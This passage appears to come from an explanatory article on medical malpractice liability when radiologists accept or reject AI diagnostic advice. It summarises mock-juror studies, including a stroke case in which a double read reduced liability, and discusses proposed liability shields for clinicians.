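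The experiment covers only cases in which rejecting the AI was a mistake. It doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice and harmed a patient. But a doctor who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, so the cases that reach court will tend to make disagreeing with the AI look reckless. Bettelheim reports that Michael Bernstein, who led the research, is concerned that radiologists will respond by ordering unnecessary scans. However, the study measured only jurors' opinions, so it doesn't show whether fear of those opinions changes what doctors do. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with one another before deciding.

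A follow-up in March 2026 suggests that how a radiologist works with the AI also affects jurors' decisions. Nearly 300 mock jurors considered the case of a patient with a suspected stroke, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. The second reading also missed the bleed, so jurors apparently gave credit for the effort.

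Hospitals could encourage that effort by allowing time for it and recording why clinicians disagreed with the software. The American Medical Association wants legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. That could make it safer to reject advice, but if the law also protected clinicians who accepted wrong advice without checking it, they would lose one reason to check.
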